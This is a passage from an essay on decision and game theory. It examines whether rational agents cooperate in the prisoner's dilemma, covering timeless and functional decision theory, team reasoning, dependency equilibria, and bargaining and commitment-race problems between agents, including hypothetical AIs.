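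The dispute about dependence also affects what counts as a fair test of a decision theory. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) remarks that believing in FDT would make you worse off if the government tortured everyone who believed in it. A reply points out that one can invent such a world for any theory, and that FDT claims to win only in fair problems, which are much like the ones Yudkowsky called decision-determined. But Schwarz had already objected that, to a causal theorist, the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on something outside the agent's control. A causal theorist would say the same about a twin's act.

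### What two rational strangers share

*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that only the way the players decide matters, so they don't have to be identical in other respects, such as hair colour or taste in food. The essay claims that two rational players decide in the same way because they are rational.

Two agents who follow causal decision theory are just as alike as two who follow timeless decision theory, but the causal agents both defect. The players' likeness gives them a reason to cooperate only if each should suppose that the other's choice would change with their own, which causal decision theorists deny.

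The essay also makes its claim harder to defend by replacing the perfect players with extremely good but limited ones. It argues that perfect rationality is incoherent because no reasoner can have unlimited computing power. But limited reasoners can have different amounts of time, take different shortcuts, start from different beliefs about each other and want different things. Humanity and the paperclip maximizer might both reason very well and still share few steps of reasoning, so calling them both rational doesn't establish that one's output depends on the other's.

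*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposes a way to get FDT's recommendations without its metaphysics. The author asks you to make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. You needn't believe that you can change the past or that keeping the commitment will be rational when the time comes. If someone copies you after you commit, even a causal decision theorist can agree that your commitment causes the copy to cooperate. But it has no such effect on a stranger who doesn't know about it. The author concedes in a note that you still need the correct counterfactuals when the other player is similar to you but not identical.

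In practice, a stranger might tell you that she follows FDT. The first commenter on *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that anyone can say this, wait for you to cooperate, and defect. Suppose that a fraction *g* of the people who call themselves timeless agents really run your computation, and the rest are impostors who always defect. If the genuine agents cooperate with everyone who makes the claim, they can expect 3*g* and the impostors 3*g* + 2. The impostors get 2 more whatever *g* is, so more people have a reason to become impostors. Once *g* falls below two thirds, the genuine agents should defect as well, and everyone gets 2.

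Genuine timeless agents can't profit by becoming impostors, for the same reason that they can't profit by deciding to think unusually, so the impostors must decide in some other way. If the players have common knowledge of each other's decision procedures, neither can be an impostor. But if they have common knowledge only that both are rational, a causal decision theorist who expects to meet a timeless agent can defect, get a payoff of 5 and consider herself perfectly rational.

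## Whether common knowledge selects cooperation over defection

If both players are certain to act alike, they will either both cooperate or both defect. A participant in the discussion of *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that symmetry can't rule out mutual defection, which is also symmetric. The author replied that whichever act is better for one player is better for the other, and that both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But a causal decision theorist can accept both points and defect, so the author still needs to explain why rational players would reach the outcome they both prefer.

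### Two conditional cooperators

Two conditional cooperators, who each cooperate only if they expect the other to cooperate, can end up both cooperating or both defecting, because whichever they both expect turns out to be correct.

The players' common knowledge is like two cards that each read "The sentence on the other card is true". Both sentences could be true or both could be false, and rereading the cards won't settle which.

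Common knowledge doesn't settle whether the players cooperate or defect either. If it is common knowledge that both are rational conditional cooperators, each further level of knowledge only adds another "if", as in the regress Yudkowsky described. The diners with sauce on their faces could use the higher levels because the cook's announcement gave their reasoning a starting point. Conditional cooperators have no such starting point, because neither will cooperate without first forming a view about the other.

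Each player knows that both would rather have 3 than 2. But you can know that the other player wants an outcome without knowing that she will do her part, since she may doubt that you will do yours.

### The same gap without temptation

The difficulty remains even when players have no temptation to exploit a cooperator, as in the game called Hi-Lo. In it, two players each choose High or Low without communicating, and they get nothing unless they match.

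| | The other chooses High | The other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose High** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **You choose Low** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, point out that standard game theory can't explain why choosing High is rational, even though it looks like the obvious choice and nearly everyone makes it in experiments. If you expect the other player to choose Low, you should choose Low too. With these payoffs, High is better only if you think she is more than 40% likely to choose it. She is in the same position, so each of you has a reason to choose High only if the other has one.

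John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, argued that if there is exactly one rational way to play a game, it must be an equilibrium. Common knowledge of rationality would let each player anticipate the other's choice and make the best reply to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this argument rules out everything except mutual defection. In Hi-Lo, it rules out neither High-High nor Low-Low.

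If common knowledge of rationality fails to produce mutual cooperation in the dilemma, that alone is poor evidence that defecting is rational. The same assumption also fails to produce High-High, yet few people would conclude that rational players might just as well choose Low.

Game theorists have tried several ways to justify High. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, though they considered this a stopgap. Harsanyi later abandoned it because of Aumann's argument about another game, the Stag Hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who hunts hares gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both hunt hares, while a lone stag hunter gets 0. Each hunter wants the other to hunt the stag whatever she plans to do herself, so her promise to hunt it is no evidence that she will. Hunting the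 stag together is the best equilibrium for both, but even an agreement to do so gives neither hunter a reason to trust the other.

Another suggestion is that High-High stands out. This may well explain why people choose High, but an outcome can stand out without giving you a reason to do your part in it. You would need to expect the other player to act on the fact that it stands out, and she would need to expect the same of you. According to a theory called virtual bargaining, players do what they would have agreed to do if they could have talked. This theory has a similar weakness, because no such agreement exists for either of them to rely on.

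You could also start from ignorance and treat the other player's two choices as equally likely. High then has an expected payoff of 1.5 and Low has 1, so you choose High. But the other player can follow this reasoning and will choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption that she was equally likely to choose either. High is still the best reply to the corrected belief, so the argument reaches a sensible conclusion, but it can't start from equal likelihood if each player already knows that the other is rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same starting assumption favours defecting.

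### A timeless program that defects against itself

An early attempt to write TDT as a program failed to reach mutual cooperation even with its own copy. The online post *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory* describes programs that can read their opponents' code and prove things about it, as FairBot does. The first version, which the post calls "Not Quite Timeless Decision Theory", works out how the opponent would respond to a program that always performs a given act. It does this for each possible act, then performs the one that would give it the best result.

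This works in Newcomb's problem. The predictor would fill the box for a program that always takes one box and leave it empty for a program that always takes two, so the timeless program takes one. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defects against an unconditional cooperator to get 5 instead of 3, and against an unconditional defector to get 2 instead of 0.

When two copies meet, the first works out that the second would defect against both an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. The first therefore assigns cooperation a value of 0 and defection a value of 2. Both copies defect as a result.

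Each program errs by replacing itself with a simpler one when it predicts its opponent. A good program should exploit an unconditional cooperator, which will cooperate anyway. So how the opponent treats that simple program is a bad guide to how it would treat a program that cooperates only on a condition.

The post tries requiring the program to prove that its opponent will respond to it as well as it would to the simple program. This prevents a different failure, in which the timeless program takes one box and finds it empty because the predictor can predict the simple programs but not the timeless one. But two copies of the timeless program still defect against each other, because each still assigns cooperating a value of 0.

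The revised version also considers conditional policies. With two acts on each side, there are four policies: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player's predicted act, or do the opposite. A copy of the program will cooperate with a matcher for the same reason it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. No other policy scores more than 3 against the copy, so the program adopts matching and tries to prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so both copies cooperate.

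The post carries a warning that this result is flawed as written, although its author later found a fix. Part of the difficulty is that a program may fail to find a proof that exists, so the length of the search matters. In the discussion of *Decision Theories, Part 3.75*, a participant considered how a repaired version called Masquerade would play against a variant of FairBot. Both programs would defect if all the proof searches had the same limit, but with the same payoffs, both would cooperate if one of Masquerade's searches stopped somewhat earlier than the others.

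Unlike FairBot, the revised program ranks the possible policies by payoff and tries for the best one, so it has a reason to aim at mutual cooperation. But it can reach mutual cooperation only because each program can read the other's code and the two searches are compatible. These conditions are much stronger than common knowledge of rationality. A commenter on the original post suggested calling the theory "telepathic" instead of "timeless".

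### One decision or two

A defender of TDT can reply that there is only one decision to make, because Yudkowsky treats the decision-maker as a computation that may run in both rooms. Soares takes a similar view in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, his comments on an essay about whether you could control what a copy of you writes on a whiteboard light-years away. He thinks such control seems like magic only if "you" refers to a single physical instance of your algorithm.

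If "you" refers to the algorithm that both players run, neither player has to guess which outcome the other is aiming for, because the algorithm's single output determines both actions. The same reasoning leads both players to choose High in Hi-Lo.

On this view, TDT selects mutual cooperation over mutual defection simply because 3 is greater than 2, assuming that a single computation produces both players' acts. To rely on this, the players need common knowledge of the payoffs and of the fact that their acts come from the same computation with the same relevant inputs. Those inputs include what each player knows about the other, at every level.

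Common knowledge that both players follow TDT does not determine whether they cooperate or defect, because each cooperates only if she puts the chance that the other runs the same computation above two thirds. Both cooperate if they put this chance at 90%, but both defect if they put it at 50% and expect anyone running a different computation to defect. Neither has a reason to change her estimate after mutual defection, because each expected the other to defect if she defected.

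If the agents had full common knowledge of each other's inputs, they would lose this freedom. Each could see that the other was making the same calculation from the same estimate, so neither could keep the estimate of 50%. TDT therefore gives a definite answer for twins but not for strangers who know only that they both accept the theory.

### Asking what we should do

Gold and Colman favour another solution, called team reasoning, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed in different versions. In standard game theory, a player asks what she should do, given what she expects the other to do. A team reasoner instead asks "What should we do?", looks for the best combination of acts, and does her part in it. In Hi-Lo the best combination is High-High. If it is common knowledge that both players reason this way, both choose High without first having to predict the other's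 act.

Caring about the other player's payoff would not achieve this. In Hi-Lo the two players always get the same amount, so giving weight to the other's interests doesn't change the game. Sympathy can help in the prisoner's dilemma, and enough of it removes the dilemma with the payoffs used here, but not with all payoffs. If exploiting a cooperator yielded 3.5 instead of 5, and each player weighed both payoffs equally, mutual cooperation would be worth 3 to each of them, mutual defection 2, and either unequal outcome 1.75. Each would want to match the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be equilibria. Gold and Colman say that most proposed solutions to the dilemma have this defect, because they make mutual cooperation an equilibrium but leave mutual defection as another.

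A team reasoner's choice depends on how she measures the good of the team. If she adds up the payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 6, an unequal outcome 5 and mutual defection 4. Bacharach allowed for the possibility that the other player isn't a team reasoner, and in general a team reasoner must take that probability into account. It makes no difference in this game, because her cooperation adds 1 to the total whatever the other player does. She will therefore cooperate even if she is certain to get 0.

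Bacharach's version therefore does select cooperation, but it does so by making the player cooperate unconditionally. A timeless agent who knew this would defect against her and get 5.

Sugden thought that team reasoning should benefit each member, so his players don't accept a loss to increase the total payoff. They reason as a team only if they have reason to believe that the other player will too. This protects them against defectors, but it seems to make the reasoning circular again, because if each player waits for assurance about the other, their rules allow both to reason as a team or neither to. The assurance has to come from something else, and Gold and Colman give the examples of a public announcement and an established convention.

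Sugden's later work requires only that an outcome give each player more than she could guarantee herself alone. Low-Low passes this test in Hi-Lo, since neither player can guarantee herself even 2, so the later theory no longer singles out High-High. The test does single out mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player can guarantee herself 2 by defecting, and mutual defection pays no more than that, so only mutual cooperation gives both players more.

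Whichever version is right, rational players might not think of themselves as a team. Bacharach regarded this as a matter of psychology, in that a person either sees the problem as one for "us" or doesn't. Sugden thinks people can choose to see themselves as a team, but that rationality does not require them to. The philosopher Susan Hurley hoped that a theory of rational choice could determine whether an individual or a group should be the agent. Gold and Colman doubt that it can, because to judge whether joining a team is a good means to an end, you must already have decided whether the individual's ends or the team's ends count. They think any argument for identifying with the group will probably have to come from morality.

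Team reasoning leads players to mutual cooperation if they are a team and know it, but common knowledge that each player is individually rational doesn't make them a team.

### Removing outcomes round by round

In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Ghislain Fourny, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, tries to derive mutual cooperation without appealing to symmetry or treating the players as a team. He assumes that each player correctly predicts the outcome and would have done so even if the outcome had been different. He also assumes that both players are rational and would still have been if either had acted differently.

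His procedure starts with the worst payoff each act could bring. The higher of these is the payoff a player can guarantee herself. The procedure removes any outcome that gives either player less than her guarantee, then recalculates the guarantees from the outcomes that remain.

| | Worst payoff from cooperating | Worst payoff from defecting | Outcomes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First round** | 0 | 2 | Both unequal outcomes |
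| **Second round** | 3 | 2 | Mutual defection |

The first round of reasoning eliminates both outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Suppose you cooperate while knowing that the other player will defect. You get 0, but you would have got at least 2 by defecting, so you are not rational. The same argument applies to her when the roles are reversed.

In the second round, suppose you both defect and you foresee this. Fourny asks what would have happened if you had cooperated. By assumption, you would still have been rational and foreseen the result. The first round showed that a rational player can't knowingly cooperate with a defector, so the other player would have cooperated too, and you would have got 3 instead of 2. Defecting was therefore irrational.

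Fourny then checks that cooperating is rational. If you had defected while the other player cooperated, she would have knowingly accepted a payoff of 0, which the assumptions rule out. She would therefore have defected too, and you would have got 2. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that remains, and he calls it the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

Cooperation does follow from Fourny's assumptions, but a causal decision theorist will reject the second round of the derivation. She thinks that if you had cooperated, you would have been making a mistake, and the other player would have defected anyway. Fourny's assumptions rule this out because they require you to be rational in every situation you might consider, including those in which you act differently. He acknowledges that this is stronger than common knowledge of rationality, which concerns only how the players actually are.

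Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass use a weaker assumption that rules out neither cooperation nor defection. They suppose that if a player had acted differently, everyone else would still have been rational. They remove an act only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some other act. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can yield from 0 to 3 and defecting from 2 to 5. These ranges overlap, so all four outcomes remain possible.

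Fourny's procedure also requires that no player be indifferent between two outcomes. In Hi-Lo, either choice may pay 0, so each player's guarantee is 0. No outcome pays less than that, so the procedure eliminates none of the four. He suggests breaking such ties with small changes to the payoffs. If a mismatch pays 0.1 to the player who chose High and 0.2 to the player who chose Low, each player's guarantee is 0.2. The first round then removes both mismatches, and the second removes Low-Low. This leaves High-High, the intuitive answer, though it is odd that the argument for High depends on breaking the ties.

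In Chicken, the procedure removes every outcome. In Fourny's version, a driver gets 3 for holding firm while the other swerves, 2 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. Swerving guarantees at least 1, so the procedure removes the crash first. Holding firm can then give only 3, which raises each driver's guarantee to 3, and no outcome gives both drivers that much. Fourny concludes that the game has no equilibrium under his assumptions, which means that two drivers in Chicken cannot both satisfy them. It would be strange to say that perfectly rational people could never play Chicken, so his assumptions are better understood as describing a special relation between players than as part of what rationality means.

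### Equilibria that permit both outcomes

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn makes the more modest claim that cooperation is at least possible for rational players. His *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) replaces the Nash equilibrium with one that allows the players' acts to depend on each other.

A dependency equilibrium is a set of probabilities for the four outcomes that meets a certain condition. The probabilities determine how likely one player is to cooperate given that the other cooperates, and how likely given that the other defects. Each player uses these conditional probabilities to calculate the expected payoff of each act. The probabilities form an equilibrium if every act that a player might perform has the highest expected payoff for that player. If a player might perform either act, both must have the same expected payoff.

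For example, suppose the probability of mutual cooperation is 0.766, that of each unequal outcome is 0.05, and that of mutual defection is 0.134. You cooperate with probability 0.816, and the other player cooperates in about 94% of those cases. You defect with probability 0.184, and she then cooperates in only about 27% of cases. The two acts have these values:

Cooperating: 3 × 0.766/0.816 ≈ 2.82

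Defecting: (5 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.134)/0.184 ≈ 2.82

The values are equal apart from rounding. The same holds for the other player because the game is symmetric, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

Swapping the first and last probabilities gives mutual defection a probability of 0.766 and mutual cooperation 0.134. Both acts are then worth about 2.18, so this is an equilibrium too. The players are exactly as likely to match as before, but now they usually defect. There are many such pairs. If the two unequal outcomes are equally likely, equilibria exist whenever their combined probability is at most one sixth, and the expected payoffs cover the whole range from 2 to 3. At that limit the players match five times in six, which is the point where EDT begins to favour cooperation.

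Mutual cooperation and mutual defection, each with probability 1, are also dependency equilibria. Spohn proves that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, and so is any pair of pure strategies that gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. He calls the equilibria that can't be improved on for everyone the most interesting or attractive, and in the prisoner's dilemma mutual cooperation is the best dependency equilibrium for both players. But he does not show that rational players must choose it.

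Spohn knew that his equilibria might look like causal nonsense, since neither player can influence the other. He answered that a common cause may have shaped both players' states of mind as they decide. The players can maintain this connection and cooperate, or break it and defect. He agreed with Davis that cooperating is rational, but thought Davis reached this conclusion too quickly, because mutual defection also satisfies the principle that people in the same situation act alike.

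Spohn's definition also determines what the players must believe in each case. If you are certain to cooperate, the probability that the other player would cooperate given that you defect has no ordinary definition, because you never defect. Spohn therefore uses distributions in which every outcome has some small probability, and lets those probabilities shrink. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if, in the limit, the probability that she cooperates given that you defect is at most one third, while mutual defection requires that the probability that she cooperates given that you cooperate be at most two thirds.

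Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium only if each player thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other would defect even if she cooperated. A player who was sure the other would match her choice would expect 3 from cooperating and only 2 from defecting, so she would cooperate. Common knowledge of the payoffs and of both players' rationality doesn't determine which of these beliefs they hold, because each belief is about what would happen if a player cooperated, and in this equilibrium neither player does.

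## Choosing among several cooperative outcomes

Two players who manage to avoid mutual defection may still disagree about what to do instead. Mutual cooperation gives each of them 3, but other outcomes are also efficient, meaning that neither player could get more unless the other got less. Suppose the other player always cooperates and you defect with probability *q*. The expected payoffs are

You: 3 + 2*q*

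Her: 3 − 3*q*

| You defect | Your payoff | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 3 |
| 10% of the time | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 25% of the time | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| One third of the time | 3.67 | 2 |

She would get 2 from mutual defection, so she does at least as well under every arrangement in the table. You could therefore refuse to settle for less than about 3.67. But she could do the same to you, and if you both hold out for 3.67, you will both defect and get 2. It is common knowledge that each of you would rather have slightly more than 2 than exactly 2. This gives each of you a reason to expect the other to give way, so you can't use it to predict who will.

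By the folk theorem, program equilibria can support any of these arrangements. A player therefore has to decide which of many equilibria to play, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that repeated games raise the same difficulty.

Which agent gives way can matter a great deal. Suppose humanity values lives, and the paperclip maximizer values paperclips, in proportion to their number. Humanity could hold out for an average of 2.5 billion lives, leaving the maximizer with one paperclip. If the maximizer instead held out for an average of 2.5 paperclips, humanity would be left with one billion lives. Compared with mutual cooperation, humanity would then lose a billion lives and the maximizer would gain half a paperclip.

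Choosing among cooperative outcomes becomes a problem when the players' decisions depend on each other but aren't the same. Perfect twins avoid it because a single computation decides for both and does best by always cooperating. In an online discussion of TDT, one participant thought that timeless agents who weren't exactly symmetrical might rightly choose other mixed strategies on the efficient frontier. Another suggested that if one kind of timeless agent outnumbered another, it might use its numbers to extract concessions.

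### Where symmetry gives out

Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2009 that his theory works only if you can treat the other agents' decisions as depending solely on your own choice. This dependence is stipulated in Newcomb's problem and follows from symmetry in the prisoner's dilemma. He had no general method for cases where many agents face asymmetrical choices and each wants to respond to how the others respond.

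A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had already used programs that refer to their own text to get cooperation in the dilemma. The commenter thought that the asymmetrical case was hard because fair division is hard, and that the same method would work once everyone accepted some division as fair. The folk theorem confirms this for two players.

With more players, there may be no stable division. The economist Robin Hanson gave Yudkowsky the example of ten selfish agents who divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer an eighth each to the four who got nothing, keeping a quarter each for themselves. All six members of the new majority gain, but another majority can always break up the latest agreement in the same way. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core.

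### A third player

A puzzle from 2011 shows how timeless agents can do badly in a group even when they can all read one another's code. Three players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives 3 to each of the others, and a player who defects keeps 2. With two players, these rules produce the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0.

A causal agent defects because defecting gains her 2 whatever the others do. A timeless agent cooperates if at least one of the others is also timeless.

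| Players | Timeless agents' choice | Each timeless agent gets | Each causal agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three timeless | Cooperate | 6 | – |
| Two timeless, one causal | Cooperate | 3 | 8 |
| One timeless, two causal | Defect | 2 | 2 |

When there are two timeless agents, each can expect the other to choose as she does. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, so they cooperate. The causal agent receives 3 from each of them in addition to her own 2.

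Now suppose that a large population plays this game in random groups of three, and that each player's payoff is her number of offspring. If a fraction *t* of the population is timeless, the two kinds of agent can expect

Timeless: 6*t* + 2(1 − *t*)²

Causal: 2 + 6*t*²

The timeless agents do better when they are in the minority and worse when they are in the majority, so the population settles at half timeless agents and half causal agents. Everyone then averages 3.5, although a population of only timeless agents would average 6. Other payoffs can make the result much worse. If a defector kept 200 and a cooperator gave 201 to each of the others, the causal agents would come to outnumber the timeless ones by a hundred to one. A program that cooperated only when both of the others were copies of itself would eventually displace both kinds.

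One defence of the timeless agents is that they did what they were trying to do. Each wants as many offspring as possible for herself, and 3 is more than 2. If she cared about her descendants over many generations, she would have to consider the disadvantage of helping her rivals multiply, and might then refuse to cooperate.

The outcome with payoffs of 3, 3 and 8 is also efficient. The timeless agents couldn't get more unless the causal agent got less. Compared with universal defection, the timeless agents gain 1 each and the causal agent gains 6, so she is in the same position as a player who has held out for 3.67.

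Whether they should refuse to cooperate alongside her depends on whether their refusal could have changed what she does. If she was always going to defect, they each lose 1 by refusing. But if her designer expected them to refuse, he would have done better to submit a program that cooperated with them, which would get 6 instead of 2. Each side would therefore like the other to adapt.

### Racing to commit

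The same conflict can arise between two players. Suppose each can either insist on 3.6, which leaves the other with 2.1, or ask for an equal share and give way if the other insists.

| | She gives way | She insists |
|---|---|---|
| **You give way** | 3, 3 | 2.1, 3.6 |
| **You insist** | 3.6, 2.1 | 2, 2 |

This is a game of Chicken. If you know she will insist, you do best to give way and take 2.1. Each of you therefore gains by making your demand irrevocable before considering the other's. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, compares this to drivers who throw their steering wheels out of the window. The first to do so wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

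Kokotajlo explains that the race turns on how much each player has learned about the other before committing, and need not depend on who commits first in time. If you work out the other player's demand before settling your own, you will have a reason to give way to it, even if she hasn't made it yet. You may therefore prefer not to think about her until you have committed. Both players would benefit if they both thought for longer, but each has a reason to stop early.

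Most people can't bind themselves so firmly. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how that would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked. An AI that can rewrite its own code might be able to make such commitments. He imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. They meet many years later and end up at war. He isn't certain this is a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

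### Why rationality may not prevent the loss

Being rational may not be enough for agents to avoid an outcome that is worse for everyone. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni says that very capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks the usual arguments for expecting this are weak.

One such argument is that conflict is always wasteful, so rational agents would agree on something better. DiGiovanni replies that a risk can be worth taking even if everyone regrets the result. In the table above, suppose you think she will give way with probability *r*. Insisting is then worth 2 + 1.6*r* and giving way is worth 2.1 + 0.9*r*, so you should insist if *r* is above one seventh. If each of you thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will give way, you will both insist and get 2, even though neither of you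 has miscalculated and both estimates may have been reasonable.

According to DiGiovanni, Yudkowsky suspects that bargaining problems have a solution partly because the prisoner's dilemma has one. DiGiovanni thinks the two are importantly different. In a collective action problem such as the prisoner's dilemma, the players agree on the outcome they want and only need a way to reach it, which conditional programs such as FairBot can provide. In a bargaining problem, they want different efficient outcomes. Becoming more intelligent doesn't obviously help, because the obstacle is another intelligent agent.

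This weakens the analogy considerably, although DiGiovanni notes that the dilemma also becomes a bargaining problem once the players can coordinate their random choices.

Agents who follow functional decision theory don't have to give in to a demand just because they have learned about it. They can act on whichever policy would have been best beforehand, so others seem to gain nothing by committing first. But if both players disregard each other's demands, they are again choosing simultaneously in the table above. DiGiovanni points out that they may also start with different expectations about each other, so both could insist on their demands.

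Even agents that accept the same decision theory may choose differently, because they may reason about the problem in different ways. DiGiovanni doubts that competition would remove these differences, since the best way to bargain depends on whom you bargain with, and successful agents may have had different opponents.

The April 2025 online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claimed that a superintelligent AI could easily resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other side until it had committed itself. Within days, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a slight conflict between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster if both raced to commit.

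A waiting period might also help. Each player would announce a commitment, see what the other had announced, and then decide whether to make her own commitment binding. Both would have to accept the delay before committing to anything, and the final decision could set off a new race to commit first.

### Agreeing on a bargaining rule

If the trouble is that the players want different efficient outcomes, they could adopt a rule for choosing one. The Nash bargaining solution selects the outcome with the highest product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. In the dilemma, disagreement gives each player 2, so when you defect with probability *q* and she always cooperates, the product is

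(1 + 2*q*)(1 − 3*q*)

This is highest when *q* is zero, and the same is true with the roles reversed, so the rule selects mutual cooperation. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain she could have had. That gain is 1.67 for each player, so this rule also selects mutual cooperation.

The rules can differ when the game isn't symmetrical. Suppose you would get 6 instead of 5 for exploiting her. The Nash solution still gives you both 3, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives you about 3.09 and her about 2.91, because your largest possible gain is now 2 while hers is still 1.67. These are the two ideas of fairness in Kokotajlo's story of the warring AIs. If one of you considers any demand above the Nash solution bullying and the other insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky share, you could both end up with 2 because you disagreed over 0.09.

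To rely on such a rule, the players must already agree on which rule to use and what will happen if they fail to agree. They must also know each other's payoffs. They don't need a common unit of value, since doubling all of one player's numbers doesn't change the outcome either rule chooses. This matters because the numbers don't measure the value of a life against that of a paperclip, so "3 each" doesn't show that the players gain equally.

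### Limiting what a greedy player can gain

Other proposals let the players disagree about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky assumes that each player has some "magical" way of identifying a fair outcome and asks what a player should do when the other identifies a different one. His example is four rounds of the dilemma, with the payoffs used here, between agents who can read each other's code. Each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. An opponent might offer to defect in only one round if you cooperate in all four, which would give you 9 and her 14. Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because otherwise anyone who could read your code would offer you only that bargain.

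But if two honest players each accept only what they consider fair, they could end up without a bargain. Suppose, in a single round, that you think 3 each is fair and she sincerely thinks that 2.4 for you and 3.4 for her is fair. Yudkowsky's rule allows you to accept an unfair bargain as long as she gets less than she would on the terms you consider fair. You could therefore accept 2.3 for yourself and 2.9 for her. She can accept this by the same rule, since she thinks you deserve 2.4. Both of you do better than the 2 you would each get without a bargain, and she gets less than the 3 you offered, so nobody has an incentive to copy her idea of fairness.

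Each player would prepare a series of offers, starting with the outcome she considers fair. Each later offer would be worse for both, and they would settle where the two series met. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises the approach by giving each player a set of outcomes in which she doesn't feel exploited.

Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that each player should receive the share the other considers fair for her. You would get 2.4 and she would get 3, which is better for both than 2.3 and 2.9. But your payoff would then depend entirely on her opinion of what you deserve, and she could lower it without reducing her own payoff. Even a small penalty for disagreement gives her a reason to be generous, but a larger one wastes more when both players are sincere.

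A simpler rule is to reject greedy demands some of the time. If she demands 3.6 and you accept with probability *a*, her expected payoff is 2 + 1.6*a*. As long as *a* is below 62.5%, she would do better to ask for 3. If she demands 3.6 anyway, you still get slightly more than 2 on average. DiGiovanni calls this kind of rule the Fair Policy. It requires each player to commit to a fair demand and to reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are.

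DiGiovanni argues that the Fair Policy solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or if your opponent chooses the best response to it. He sees no reason to be confident of either. You adopted the policy without waiting to see hers, because you didn't want her to exploit you. She may have committed to 3.6 for the same reason. If so, there is more than a one-in-three chance that you will both get 2.

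I think this is a good objection to the claim that the policy prevents conflict, but it isn't a reason to give in to every greedy demand. If greedy players always got what they asked for, more people would become greedy.

DiGiovanni has a further objection to settling where two series of offers meet. He imagines an AI called Clippy bargaining with one called Friendly. Clippy is very confident that Friendly will back down without a procedure for compromise, and doesn't much mind the risk of a fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know that the worst outcome is no longer possible and may demand more, so Clippy declines to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would need a way to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure.

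### Making disagreement less costly

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a more cautious approach, called a safe Pareto improvement. The players change the game in a way that guarantees each of them at least what she would have got from the original, however the two would have played it. They don't have to agree on which bargain is fair or estimate how likely they were to fight.

For instance, you and the other player might agree that if you both insist on 3.6, you will toss a coin to decide who exploits whom. Each of you then expects 2.5 instead of 2. If you both bargain as you would have without the agreement, it can't lower either player's expected payoff, and it raises both whenever your demands conflict.

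But you might not bargain as before. If she gives way with probability *r*, insisting is now worth 2.5 + 1.1*r* and giving way is still worth 2.1 + 0.9*r*. Insisting is better whatever she does, so you will both insist and get 2.5 each, even if you would otherwise have settled on 3 each. The agreement therefore has to include a commitment to bargain as though a clash were still worth 2 to each player, and each must be able to trust the other to keep it.

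DiGiovanni considers safe Pareto improvements the closest thing he knows to a solution that greater capability could bring about, but he doesn't think they are certain to work. The players would have to make their commitments credible before either had settled on a demand, and in a race they may not have time. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.
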